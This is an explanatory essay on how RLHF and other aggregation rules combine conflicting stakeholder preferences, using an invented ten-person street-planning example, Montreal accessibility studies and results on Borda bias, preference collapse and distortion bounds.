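# Combining conflicting stakeholder values in AI alignment: single scores, bargaining, and how to report the results

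## What is being combined, and what are the ways to combine it?

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems act in line with what people intend and value. The usual methods suit a system that serves one person, or many people who broadly agree. But an AI system that moderates a forum or advises a city on rebuilding a street affects many people, whose wishes may conflict. Somebody then has to choose a procedure for combining many judgements into one decision, and that procedure determines whose wishes go unmet.

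A decision's stakeholders are the people it affects. A stakeholder group is a set of stakeholders counted together because they share a relevant need or view, such as wheelchair users or shop owners. The standard way to write down their judgements is as utility, a number for how good a person or group judges an outcome to be for them. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that such a number can represent any set of preferences that meets certain consistency conditions. They doubt that people always meet those conditions, so utility is already a simplification before different people's values are combined. For example, someone may care about two things but have no rate at which to trade one for the other.

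An aggregation rule is any procedure that turns many people's judgements into one decision or ranking. Social choice theory, the field that studies such rules, treats them as mappings from inputs to an output, so majority voting and dictatorship both count. Even three voters and two options, with ties allowed, give 6,561 possible rules by the counting method in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. Choosing one requires an argument about which principles a rule should satisfy.

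For language models, the aggregation rule is usually part of a training procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a learned function that gives each answer one score r, so that differences in score predict the annotators' choices. In the common Bradley–Terry form, the predicted chance that answer a beats answer b is 1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))), so equal scores predict an even split and a one-point lead predicts that a wins about 73% of the time. Further training pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The formula doesn't take into account who made each comparison. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that the method treats annotators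 as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. When annotators want different things, fitting the reward model amounts to applying an aggregation rule closely related to the Borda count, an old voting rule, even if the developers don't think of it that way.

### A street with ten users

In an example with invented numbers, an AI planning tool advises on a street with ten users: six majority residents (M), three seniors (S) and one wheelchair user (W). Four measures are available, each with a cost and a per-person utility for each group.

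| Measure | Cost | Each M | Each S | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: trees and paving | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| B: terraces | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| C: benches and lighting | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| D: ramps | 3 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

The budget is 10 and all four measures together cost 13, so at most three fit. A package is a set of measures that fits within the budget, and a person's utility for a package is the sum of their utilities for its measures. Since no measure harms anyone, adding a third measure to a package of two never lowers anyone's utility, which leaves four candidate packages.

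| Package | Cost | Each M | Each S | W | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 10 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 6.7 |
| ABD | 10 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 5.7 |
| ACD | 10 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 5.8 |
| BCD | 9 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 4.6 |

The average weights each group by its size. For ABC it is (6 × 8 + 3 × 6 + 1 × 1) / 10 = 6.7, compared with 5.8 for ACD, the runner-up. A tool that maximises the average therefore recommends trees, terraces and benches, and leaves the wheelchair user with a utility of 1 on a street without ramps.

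*Negotiative Alignment* (Mushkani, Berard and Koseki, 2025) describes a real case similar to the example. The researchers worked with 35 Montreal residents, including wheelchair users, seniors, LGBTQIA2+ people and immigrants, and had some of them judge pictures of the city's streets. The participants had no budget to spend, but they disagreed in similar ways.

### Disagreement about facts and disagreement about values

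Suppose a majority resident prefers ABC and the wheelchair user prefers ACD. They may disagree partly about facts, such as whether the kerb already has a usable ramp or how many people the terraces would draw. The rest of their disagreement is about what to want. The American philosopher Charles Leslie Stevenson called these disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* describes his example of a union and a company in a dispute over wages. They may disagree about how far the cost of living has risen and what the company earns, and figures can settle that. They may also agree on every figure and still want different wages, so the dispute stays open. Or both sides may accept a settlement while some of the facts remain in doubt.

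The Montreal study shows roughly this split. In three focus groups of three to five people, participants rated pictures of streets individually and then discussed their ratings. The discussion cleared up misunderstandings, such as whether a street had ramps, but didn't resolve disagreements that Mushkani and colleagues trace to identity or cultural experience. Only twelve people did the rating task, and a longer discussion might have shifted some of their views further, so the study supports the distinction but doesn't measure how much disagreement is of each kind.

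The difference matters for aggregation because a factual question has a right answer, and majority voting can be a good way to find it. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, shows that if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and voters err independently, then a majority is more reliable than any single voter and approaches certainty as the group grows. If eleven voters are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time. If they are each right 40% of the time, that falls to about 25%. No such theorem applies to attitudes, where a larger majority means only that more people want something.

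The conditions can fail even on factual questions. Nine people who have never taken a wheelchair over a kerb may all misjudge it in the same way, so their errors are not independent. Information can settle a factual dispute, but perhaps only one person in ten has it. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (Fazelpour and Fleisher, 2025) argues that annotators can disagree over a label because their experience and expertise differ, as well as their values, and that a majority vote may discard the judgments of those who know most. The results it lists include models that mislabel African American English as toxic and models that miss homophobic hate speech.

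Stevenson thought that moral problems almost always involve both kinds of disagreement. If a resident marks ABC as better than ACD, a developer can't tell from the mark alone whether the resident believes the ramps are unnecessary or simply cares more about terraces. The developer therefore can't tell which disputes more information would resolve.

### What ratings, rankings and comparisons record

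There are three common ways to collect judgements. In a rating, a person grades each option separately, for instance from 1 to 7. In a ranking, they put all the options in order. In a pairwise comparison, the usual input to RLHF, they pick the better of two options, and enough comparisons by a consistent person determine a ranking.

Rankings and comparisons don't show how much someone prefers one option to another. In the street example, a majority resident ranks ABC one place above ABD, and the wheelchair user ranks it one place below. The difference is worth 1 unit of utility to the resident and 5 to the wheelchair user, but it appears as one place in both rankings.

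Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, describe the same loss in chatbot training. Nearly everyone will prefer an answer with a spelling error fixed to the same answer without the fix, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. Both choices are nearly unanimous, so a Bradley–Terry model assigns the two improvements about the same value. How often people choose an answer measures how many of them agree and how reliably, not how strongly they prefer it. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only such comparisons can always find the best available model. Their theorem concerns one developer who must trade off quality across many prompts, and they say they are not combining different people's preferences. Strength of preference matters at least as much when there are many people, since their gains and losses have to be weighed against each other.

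Ratings record something about strength of preference, and they are quick to give. But Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) note in *The Benefits of Diversity* that people use the scale inconsistently, and that good options crowd together at the top, where the grades no longer separate them. Comparisons separate close options better but take more effort, because the judge has to keep two things in mind. Fageot and colleagues propose collecting both. Their statistical model puts the two kinds of judgement on one scale by treating a rating as a comparison with an imaginary neutral option, whose position it estimates from the data. They find that, for a fixed collection effort, the mixture can beat either kind alone when the order of the best options matters most.

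How people are asked for their preferences can change what they appear to prefer. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings and pairwise choices separately for the same chatbot answers, then checked whether the higher-rated answer was also the one people chose. Across 500 pairs judged by humans, the two disagreed 58% of the time. This figure overstates the conflict, because it counts a tie in the ratings and a definite choice as a disagreement. Ties must have been common, since about four fifths of the ratings fell in the top three of seven grades. The mismatches also came mostly from pairs that annotators saw as close. Still, some mismatches reflect a change of standard. Annotators gave denser answers higher ratings, but paid more attention to accuracy when they saw two answers side by side.

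In Montreal, Mushkani and colleagues found that rating streets on a four-point scale could mask conflicts that showed up sharply when people had to rank them, especially between accessibility and looks. The ratings did capture finer shades of opinion. The comparison is loose, because twelve people rated twenty pictures on four criteria, while seventeen people ranked seven pictures on twelve criteria. Still, it fits the general pattern that rankings bring out conflicts while ratings give some idea of how much is at stake in them.

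### Whether one person's 6 equals another's

Adding utilities across people also assumes interpersonal comparability, meaning that one person's utility can be measured on the same scale as another's. The average of 6.7 for ABC is meaningful only if a unit is worth the same for a majority resident as for the wheelchair user. If the wheelchair user had answered on a scale ten times as long, they would have given the four packages 10, 60, 70 and 70. Their ranking and the proportions between their numbers would be unchanged, but the average would be 7.6 for ABC and 12.1 for ACD, so the recommendation would flip because of a choice of units.

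People's utilities can be compared by units or by levels. Comparing units shows whether one person gains more from a change than another loses, and a rule that maximises the sum needs this. Comparing levels shows who is worse off, which is enough for a rule based only on the position of the worst-off person. The economist Kenneth Arrow, who founded modern social choice theory, rejected both, writing that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". Many of his successors allow comparisons in some settings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, comparisons are easier to defend when the numbers stand for resources or for what a person is able to do than when they stand for private feeling. For example, it is easier to compare whether two people can get down the street than how pleased they are with it.

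Ratings are hard to compare between people, since one person's "good" may be another's "excellent". Money only partly solves this problem. Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators how much they would pay to have the better answer instead of the worse one, reasoning that five dollars is worth five times one dollar, and gathered such amounts for more than 25,000 pairs of answers. To make annotators comparable, they then divided each person's amounts by the spread of that person's amounts. This correction is sensible for one developer's purposes. Among stakeholders with opposed interests, however, it would erase a real difference, because a person with a lot at stake across all the choices would be treated the same as a person with little at stake. Leaving the amounts uncorrected is also a problem, because people with more money can offer more for the same benefit.

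The street example simply assumes comparability: a 6 means the same for everyone.

### Three routes to a decision

The most familiar method is to maximise a single aggregated score. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) writes this score as F(U₁, …, Uₙ), where each U is one party's utility and F is a welfare function, a formula that turns the list of utilities into one number. F may be the sum, the product, the minimum or something more elaborate. RLHF also maximises a single score, although its formula comes from a statistical model and nobody has to defend it as a view about fairness. Stakeholders have no further role once they have reported their utilities, which gives them a reason to misreport. For example, a resident who wants terraces can overstate how much they want them. The paper reviews methods meant to make honest reporting in each stakeholder's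 interest.

Bargaining starts from the default outcome, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement, and looks for an outcome that all of them have reason to accept instead. The parties may negotiate in person, or a formula may replace the negotiation. Bargaining can also use a single score. The best-known formula, the Nash bargaining solution, maximises the product of the parties' gains over the default, and Cai and colleagues group bargaining objectives with welfare functions. Bargaining adds the default and the idea that a party can refuse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour actual agreement over adding up preferences. Under their approach, stakeholders would negotiate the standards for each AI system according to its role, and different systems could follow different standards.

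Another option is to keep several outputs or models. *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models* (Shapira, Xiong and Singh) describes learning a set of reward functions in which the share that scores one answer above another matches the share of annotators who prefer it. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) lists the usual aims for the output as covering the range of views, steering towards a chosen one, or representing each in proportion. This approach can work for a chatbot, which can give different people different answers, but the ten users of the street have to share whatever gets built.

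## How does a single score hide what a minority needs?

On the street with ten users, the tool that maximised average utility left out the ramps even though it had everyone's utilities. A developer who relies on RLHF has much less information, because details about the wheelchair user are lost at several points between the user's judgement and the final recommendation.

### Counting heads

ABC has the higher average because the majority is large. Moving from ACD to ABC gives each of the six majority residents 3 more units, a total gain of 18. Each of the three seniors loses 1 unit and the wheelchair user loses 6, a total loss of 9. ABC therefore comes out ahead by 9 units, or 0.9 per person. The wheelchair user loses twice as much as any majority resident gains, but the six residents' combined gain outweighs that loss. Someone who thinks the right goal is to maximize total utility should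 accept this result. If the wheelchair user lost more than 15 units from the move, the tool would recommend ACD.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that uses RLHF to train a chatbot to help high school students apply to college. The company asks its customers which answers they find helpful, including whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out. This slightly improves the answers for most users but seriously harms the few who need the grant to afford college. Maximising average utility would keep the information in, because the few gain far more from it than the many lose, so averaging utilities can't explain the omission.

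### What anonymous comparisons leave out

The developer in this example never learns how much the grant matters to anyone, because comparisons don't show strength of preference. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even with unlimited anonymous comparisons, no algorithm can always rank the options by average utility.

Halpern and colleagues describe two populations. In one, nobody cares which of two answers they get. In the other, half the people strongly want the first answer and half strongly want the second. Both split 50–50, so the data look the same. The survey also reports that asking each person for two comparisons instead of one can help a lot, because the developer then sees which judgements the same person holds. Under some assumptions about how preferences are structured, that is enough to work out what types of voter there are and how common each is.

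### Why the fitted reward ranks by Borda count

A developer who fits one Bradley–Terry reward model to everyone's comparisons ends up ranking the answers by Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it and half a point for every tie. On the street, the scores are as follows.

| Package | Points from each M (6) | Points from each S (3) | Points from W (1) | Borda score |
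|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 3 | 2 | 0 | 24 |
| ACD | 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| ABD | 2 | 0 | 1 | 13 |
| BCD | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 5.5 |

Now suppose ABC would block the wheelchair user's only way out of the house, so its utility for them is −50 instead of 1. ABC's average drops from 6.7 to 1.6, the lowest of the four packages. But the wheelchair user already ranked ABC last, so all four Borda scores stay the same and ABC still wins.

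The link between Bradley–Terry and Borda has a short proof, which Halpern and colleagues set out. Let p(a, b) be the share of people who prefer answer a to answer b. Write the Bradley–Terry prediction for that share as s(r(a) − r(b)), where s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)). Training looks for the scores r that minimise the sum, over all pairs, of −p(a, b) × log s(r(a) − r(b)). At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero. For answer a this gives

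average over b of s(r(a) − r(b)) = average over b of p(a, b).

The right-hand side is the Borda score of a, written as the share of comparisons it wins. (An answer's comparison with itself counts as a tie.) The left-hand side is the share the model predicts, which equals f(r(a)), where f(t) is the average over b of s(t − r(b)). Since f is the same for every answer and always increases with t, one answer gets a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

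The identity behind the proof goes back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring tournaments, and Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to RLHF. It assumes unlimited data and a model that can give each answer any score. For the street, the fitted rewards are about 1.1 for ABC, 0.3 for ACD, −0.3 for ABD and −1.2 for BCD. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, favours answers in the same Borda order.

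A Borda score also depends on which other options people see. If the tool generated fourteen near-copies of BCD and asked about those too, ACD would overtake ABC even though no user had changed their mind. ACD gets 9.5 of the ten users against BCD, while ABC gets 9, so each copy gives ACD another half point over ABC. This can easily happen in practice because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers in crowded regions, but the developer has to decide which answers count as similar. Shirali and colleagues find the same sensitivity without copies. In one of their examples, raising the share of a third answer in the comparison data from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two ranks higher.

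People can also gain by misreporting their preferences here. If the three seniors falsely put ABC last, and the wheelchair user claims to prefer ACD to BCD, then ABC and ACD tie at 18 points. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists such strategic labelling and the loss of rare but important preferences among the failures to expect from Borda-like training. Majority residents can misreport too, and they outnumber the minority.

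### Taking a majority vote first

Many developers collect several labels for each comparison and keep only the majority's choice, treating the minority's labels as mistakes. According to Halpern and colleagues, fitting a Bradley–Terry model to these majority labels produces a different rule, Copeland's, which ranks options by how many head-to-head majority votes they win.

In the street example, ABC beats ABD and BCD by 9 to 1 and ACD by 6 to 4. ABD beats both ACD and BCD by 6 to 4. ACD beats BCD by 9 to 0, with the wheelchair user undecided. The Copeland order is therefore ABC, ABD, ACD, BCD, which is how the majority residents rank the packages. With six of the ten votes, they win every comparison, and the result would be the same if the other four people had never answered. Those four did affect the Borda count, which put ACD second.

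Collecting only one label per comparison doesn't avoid this, because one label is also all-or-nothing. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF follows pairwise majorities when a single evaluator labels each comparison. So whether a developer gets something like Borda or Copeland depends on how they handle the labels, which they may regard as data cleaning.

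### When a restricted model overrules everyone

The Borda theorem assumes that each answer's score can be set independently. A real reward model has to score answers it has never seen, so it computes every score from the same set of parameters. Sharing parameters can break even unanimity, the minimal guarantee that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher score.

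Suppose, as an extreme case, that the score can only be a constant times the length of the answer. Everyone prefers a ten-line answer to a one-line answer, and a one-line answer to a two-line answer. The two comparisons that involve the ten-line answer push the constant up strongly because the differences in length are large. The comparison between one line and two lines pushes it down only weakly. The fitted constant is positive, so the model scores the two-line answer above the one-line answer, even though everyone prefers the one-line answer of the two.

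Halpern and colleagues report a theorem that covers Bradley–Terry training and a broad family of similar methods. When reward models are linear in a fixed set of features, there are always some populations and answers for which the fitted model reverses a unanimous preference. Later work extended this result to richer models. The theorem doesn't say how often this happens in practice. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* reports a partial remedy, in which a suitable reweighting of the Bradley–Terry loss can restore unanimity. Still, if shared parameters can override a preference that everyone holds, a preference that only wheelchair users hold is presumably at greater risk, because fewer comparisons support it.

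### Optimising against the score

The reward model only ranks the answers, but training the language model towards high scores can make it give the top-ranked answer almost every time, even if that answer scores only slightly higher than the others. In the idealised case, the trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model times e^(k × r), where r is the answer's reward and k measures how strongly the developer trains for high scores.

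Suppose the planning tool starts out equally likely to recommend any of the four packages. At k = 1, with the rewards above, it recommends ABC about 56% of the time and ACD about 24% of the time. At k = 5, it recommends ABC about 98% of the time, even though no one's preferences have changed.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme case "preference collapse", where the model ignores the minority's preference. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other, an accurate reward model scores the first only 0.04 higher. A model trained only to maximise that reward will still give the first answer every time.

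The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model does limit this collapse, but it brings in the starting model's own leanings. If people split evenly between two answers and the starting model gives one of them 95% of the time, the trained model will still give that answer 95% of the time. Xiao and colleagues checked two models that were small even in 2024, OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B. For most pairs of answers, the starting model favoured one almost completely, while the reward model's predictions were much more evenly spread. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because the probability of a text shrinks with every word. So the answer that remains after a collapse may be the one the starting model favoured, whether or not a majority wants it.

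Their remedy replaces most of the penalty with a bonus for variety, to make the model give each answer about as often as people prefer it. It reduced the mismatch by 29% in Llama-2-7B and 41% in OPT-1.3B. This helps a chatbot that answers the same question many times, but it does little for the street because the city will rebuild it only once.

### How much average utility can be lost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how far a training method can fall short of the best achievable average utility. It assumes that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that a person picks a over b with probability s(β × (u(a) − u(b))). The Bradley–Terry parameter β determines how reliably choices follow utilities. Near β = 0, people choose almost at random, and at a very high β they nearly always pick what they prefer. The distortion of a method is the best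 achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations and with unlimited data. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that the method may achieve only half of the best possible average utility.

If each user gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

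which is about half of β when β is large. Gölz and colleagues suggest a rough value for β: if people pick their least favourite option over their favourite 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34.

Their proof sets β = 4.6 and supposes that a hidden minority, 2.3% of users, have a utility of 1 for one special answer and 0 for all the others. Everyone else gets 0 from the special answer and 0.01 from each of the others. The special answer then has an average utility of about 0.023, and the others have just under 0.01. When comparing the special answer with another, the minority choose it 99% of the time, 49 percentage points above chance, and the majority choose it about 1.15 points below chance. Weighted by group size, these effects cancel out, so every answer, including the special one, wins half its comparisons. The data are therefore equivalent to coin tosses, and any method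 can find the special answer only by luck, which is unlikely when there are many answers.

The loss occurs because the curve s flattens out. The minority's stake is 100 times as large as a majority user's, but it shifts their choices only about 43 times as much. Dividing 100 by 43 gives roughly the 2.34 in the bound.

RLHF does worse than this. If there is no limit on how far the trained model can move from the starting model, RLHF's distortion is at least about β when β is large. It can't exceed the square of the bound above, or about 5.5 for β = 4.6. If the model has to stay close to its starting point, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. If the developer draws the two answers in each comparison in a correlated way instead of independently, the distortion can be arbitrarily large for any β.

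The exponential case needs three answers. Most people love c, get a little from a and nothing from b, while a tiny minority loves only b. Nearly all comparisons involve c, which usually wins. The minority's few wins for b can still outweigh a's slightly better results against c, giving b a higher reward than a. The starting model almost never produces c, and training can't move it far enough to change that, so training can only shift it between a and b, and it shifts toward b. The majority loses out here, which shows that distortion, a measure of lost average utility, can reflect more than a minority's unmet needs.

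The exponential result also depends on a large mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the starting model gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can get when the two match. Haghtalab has since co-written another paper on the question, *RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*, which Halpern and colleagues cite. Its title suggests a milder view.

### Choosing by lottery

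Nash learning from human feedback, an existing method, does reach the lower bound. It works directly with the comparisons, without a reward model, and builds on the maximal lottery, an idea from voting theory.

A lottery gives each answer a probability. To compare two lotteries, draw an answer from each and see what share of people prefer the first. A maximal lottery is one that no other lottery beats on average. One always exists, because the comparison is a symmetric zero-sum game, and John von Neumann proved that such games have an optimal strategy. If one answer beats every other by majority, the maximal lottery always picks it. When majorities prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, no answer beats both of the others, so the lottery mixes the three. Nash learning trains a language model towards such a lottery by having it compete against versions of itself.

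The proof that this attains the bound takes only a few steps. Since nothing beats the maximal lottery, it wins at least half the time against every alternative, including the one with the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues show that the win rate of any x over any y is at most

1/2 + β × (L × U(x) − ℓ × U(y)),

where U is average utility. L = 1/4 is the slope of the curve s at its steepest point, and ℓ = (s(β) − 1/2) / β is its average slope between a utility gap of 0 and a gap of 1. Let x be the lottery and y the best alternative. The win rate is at least 1/2, so L × U(x) must be at least ℓ × U(y). The best alternative is therefore at most L / ℓ times as good as the lottery, and L / ℓ works out to exactly the lower bound. The proof for Borda has to use the inequality twice, because Borda compares its winner with the best option only through their results against other options. That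 is where the square comes from.

Despite its name, Nash learning is a form of voting, unrelated to the Nash bargaining solution. Its "players" are two lotteries, not two groups of stakeholders. There is no default outcome against which to measure anyone's gain, and no one can refuse a proposal. In the street example, ABC beats every other package by majority, so the maximal lottery always selects ABC and the wheelchair user has no chance of getting a ramp.

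The guarantee also covers only the average over the whole population. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested what happens to groups within it. They took ratings of four coffees from 3,369 people, simulated one comparison per person, and measured distortion separately for six overlapping groups defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise. For the group that did worst, Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28, compared with 1.12 for picking a coffee at random. Nash learning raised average utility for the population but left several groups worse off than a random choice would have.

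A method that used each person's group memberships and could serve people differently reduced the figure to 1.08. Brodkey and colleagues chose the groups partly because their tastes differed from the average, so the gap may be smaller for other groups. Their method also can't help on a street that everyone shares.

### What speaks for a single score

The Borda count can help minorities because it favors options that many people find acceptable over options that some love and others hate. If ABC is technically impossible, the remaining packages get 13.5 Borda points for ACD, 12 for ABD and 4.5 for BCD. Majority voting would choose ABD, because six people prefer it, and leave each senior with a utility of 3. Borda chooses ACD, which gives the seniors and the wheelchair user 7 each and the majority residents 5.

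The same tendency can look like a fault. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally common types of reader. The first gets a utility of 4 from long summaries, 1 from medium ones and 0 from short ones. The second gets 4 from short, 1 from medium and 0 from long. The third gets 1 from medium and 0 from the others. Borda picks the medium length, although long and short summaries both have a higher average utility. Shirali and colleagues call this mediocrity promotion. But only the medium summary leaves nobody with 0, so someone who cares most about the worst-off reader would choose it too.

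Shirali and colleagues also find the pattern in real data, from a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric car for their next purchase. They treated the four possible replies as options and estimated utilities for Republicans, Democrats and people who lean to neither party. The Borda winner was a reply that each group ranked only second or third, while "not at all likely" had the highest average utility. A moderate change in how often each reply appeared in the comparisons produced a different Borda winner.

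Ignoring strength of preference can also be protective. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Borda in effect replaces each person's utility for an option with its percentile among all the options for that person, which usually shrinks extreme values. This hurts the students who need the Pell Grant. But a score that responds to intensity would cater to whoever holds the most extreme preferences, which they warn could be quite dangerous.

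A single score also has practical advantages. It saves computation. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (Halpern, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls a separate reward function for each of millions of people computationally prohibitive. A single score is also consistent, because numbers can't form the kind of cycle that majority votes can. And it is fairly easy to audit, since anyone with the data can recompute the scores and check that the system recommended the highest-scoring option.

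But an audit of the scores wouldn't reveal the disagreement behind them. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on data in which some annotators had judged answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, the combined model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness labels. That second model was useless for judging helpfulness, so a developer couldn't simply switch to it. When the researchers instead estimated a range of scores for each answer, the width of the ranges showed that the data mixed different standards, even without a record of which standard each annotator had used.

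Using a single score loses little when people mostly agree or when their disagreement looks like random noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, then the Borda order matches the order of average utilities under mild conditions. The loss is also smaller at low values of β, where people often pick the option they like less. At β = 1 the lower bound on distortion is only 1.08, because people's error rate reveals how close the options are, whereas choices made without error reveal nothing about how strongly people prefer an option. Brodkey and colleagues show that a method with their groupwise guarantee loses little for any group whose members share a favourite answer, even if other groups want something else.

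None of these conditions would help the wheelchair user much. The disagreement over the street is largely about the ramps, which are worth 6 to one person and at most 1 to anyone else, so it isn't noise. A low β would make average utility easier to estimate, but ABC has the highest average anyway. The wheelchair user's group has no internal disagreement, but everyone has to share one street. Training to maximise the score of the worst-served group, as MaxMin-RLHF does, would at least change which package wins.

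## How much do groups disagree in practice, and what do developers do about it?

Mushkani, Berard and Koseki asked people similar to the ten invented street users about real streets in Montreal. They drew the criteria for their ranking task, such as comfort, security and maintenance, from 28 interviews. In the rating task, twelve people graded twenty streets from 1 to 4 on accessibility, practicality, inclusivity and aesthetics.

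### What the averages hid in Montreal

Wheelchair users diverged most from the others on accessibility and practicality. LGBTQIA2+ participants cared more about inclusion and liveliness, and seniors about security. The rows below come from an appendix that lists the average rating from each of six groups, one of which is people with disabilities. The last column gives the rating that participants agreed on in a group discussion. The appendix also supplies the data for the study's negotiation prototype.

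| Street and criterion | Disability group | Other five groups | Average of the six | Agreed in discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18, practicality | 1 | 3.2 to 4 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 18, accessibility | 1 | 2 to 3.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 16, practicality | 1 | 2.8 to 4 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| 4, accessibility | 1 | 2 to 3.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 6, accessibility | 4 | 2 to 2.6 | 2.5 | 1 |

On the study's scale, a practicality rating of 3 means "adequately functional" and 1 means non-functional. A planner who saw only the average for street 18 would therefore think it worked well enough. The disability group gave both that street and street 16 the lowest rating on all four criteria.

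Street 6 shows a gap in the other direction. Across the twenty streets, the disability group gave accessibility a 1 four times and a 4 four times. Its mean rating was 2.55, slightly higher than the 2.28 for all six groups together. An accessible street elsewhere doesn't help someone who can't get down street 18, but a city that compared only these means would conclude that disabled residents found its streets a little more accessible than other people did.

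Discussion settled factual misunderstandings, but not disagreements about how people should use a space and what it symbolised. The agreed ratings are harder to interpret, because they don't show whether dissenters learned something or just gave way. On street 18, discussion lowered the practicality rating towards the disability group's view. On street 4, the agreed rating was "fully accessible for all users", although the disability group had called the street inaccessible. The discussion groups were also small, so the results depended heavily on who was there.

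These cases show that an average can hide a severe problem, but they can't show how common such problems are. With twelve raters in six groups, each group had about two people. All but one of the disability group's 80 ratings are whole numbers, so many may come from a single person. *Street Review* (2025), a related Montreal study, included thirteen elderly women but only two people with mobility impairments. Mushkani and colleagues also had no comparison group of majority residents, so they couldn't compare the groups with the people whose preferences would dominate a citywide average.

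### Differences between groups, and within them

A much larger study, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), collected 27,375 ratings of chatbot answers from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers on five qualities: toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. The prompts all concerned gender, and the answers came from a model without safety filtering so that participants would see some bad ones.

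At least two people rated each answer, and the average was about three. Their ratings differed in 85% of cases, but this figure counts any difference on the five-point scale, even between "agree" and "strongly agree". Three people choosing ratings at random would differ 96% of the time.

The differences between groups are more informative:

| Group | Compared with | Difference in ratings |
|---|---|---|
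| Men | Women | 18% less toxic, 20.9% less stereotypically biased |
| Conservatives | Liberals | 27.9% more sensitive, 27% more emotionally aware |
| Black participants | White participants | 58% more sensitive, 44% more emotionally aware |
| Aged 51–60 | Aged 18–30 | 40.6% less helpful |

These percentages come from a regression for ordered grades, where they normally describe the odds of giving a higher grade, so they don't mean that men's toxicity grades were 18% lower on the scale.

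Members of the same group also disagreed a lot. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. Giving each group one utility, as the street example does, would hide much of the disagreement in these data.

The researchers then fine-tuned seven language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on ratings from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 points lower on toxicity, on a 100-point scale, than models trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 4.9 points, and training on White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised it by 4.6 points.

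The experiment shows that a model changes with the people who rate its training data, but it doesn't show that some groups give better feedback. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored all the results. Its scores agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but it applied one standard of emotional awareness to everyone. Black participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than White participants did, so the two groups may have meant different things by the term. To find out whether each group got what it wanted, the researchers would have had to ask each group to judge the results.

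### How developers handle the ratings

How the researchers processed the ratings had a larger effect than which group they chose. They trained models on five versions of the same toxicity data and measured how much each reduced toxicity compared with no fine-tuning.

| How disagreement was handled | Reduction in toxicity (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 24.2 |
| Average the ratings | 22.9 |
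| Take the majority's rating | 15.8 |
| Keep only the first person's rating | 14.6 |
| Keep only answers on which everyone agreed | 3.9 |

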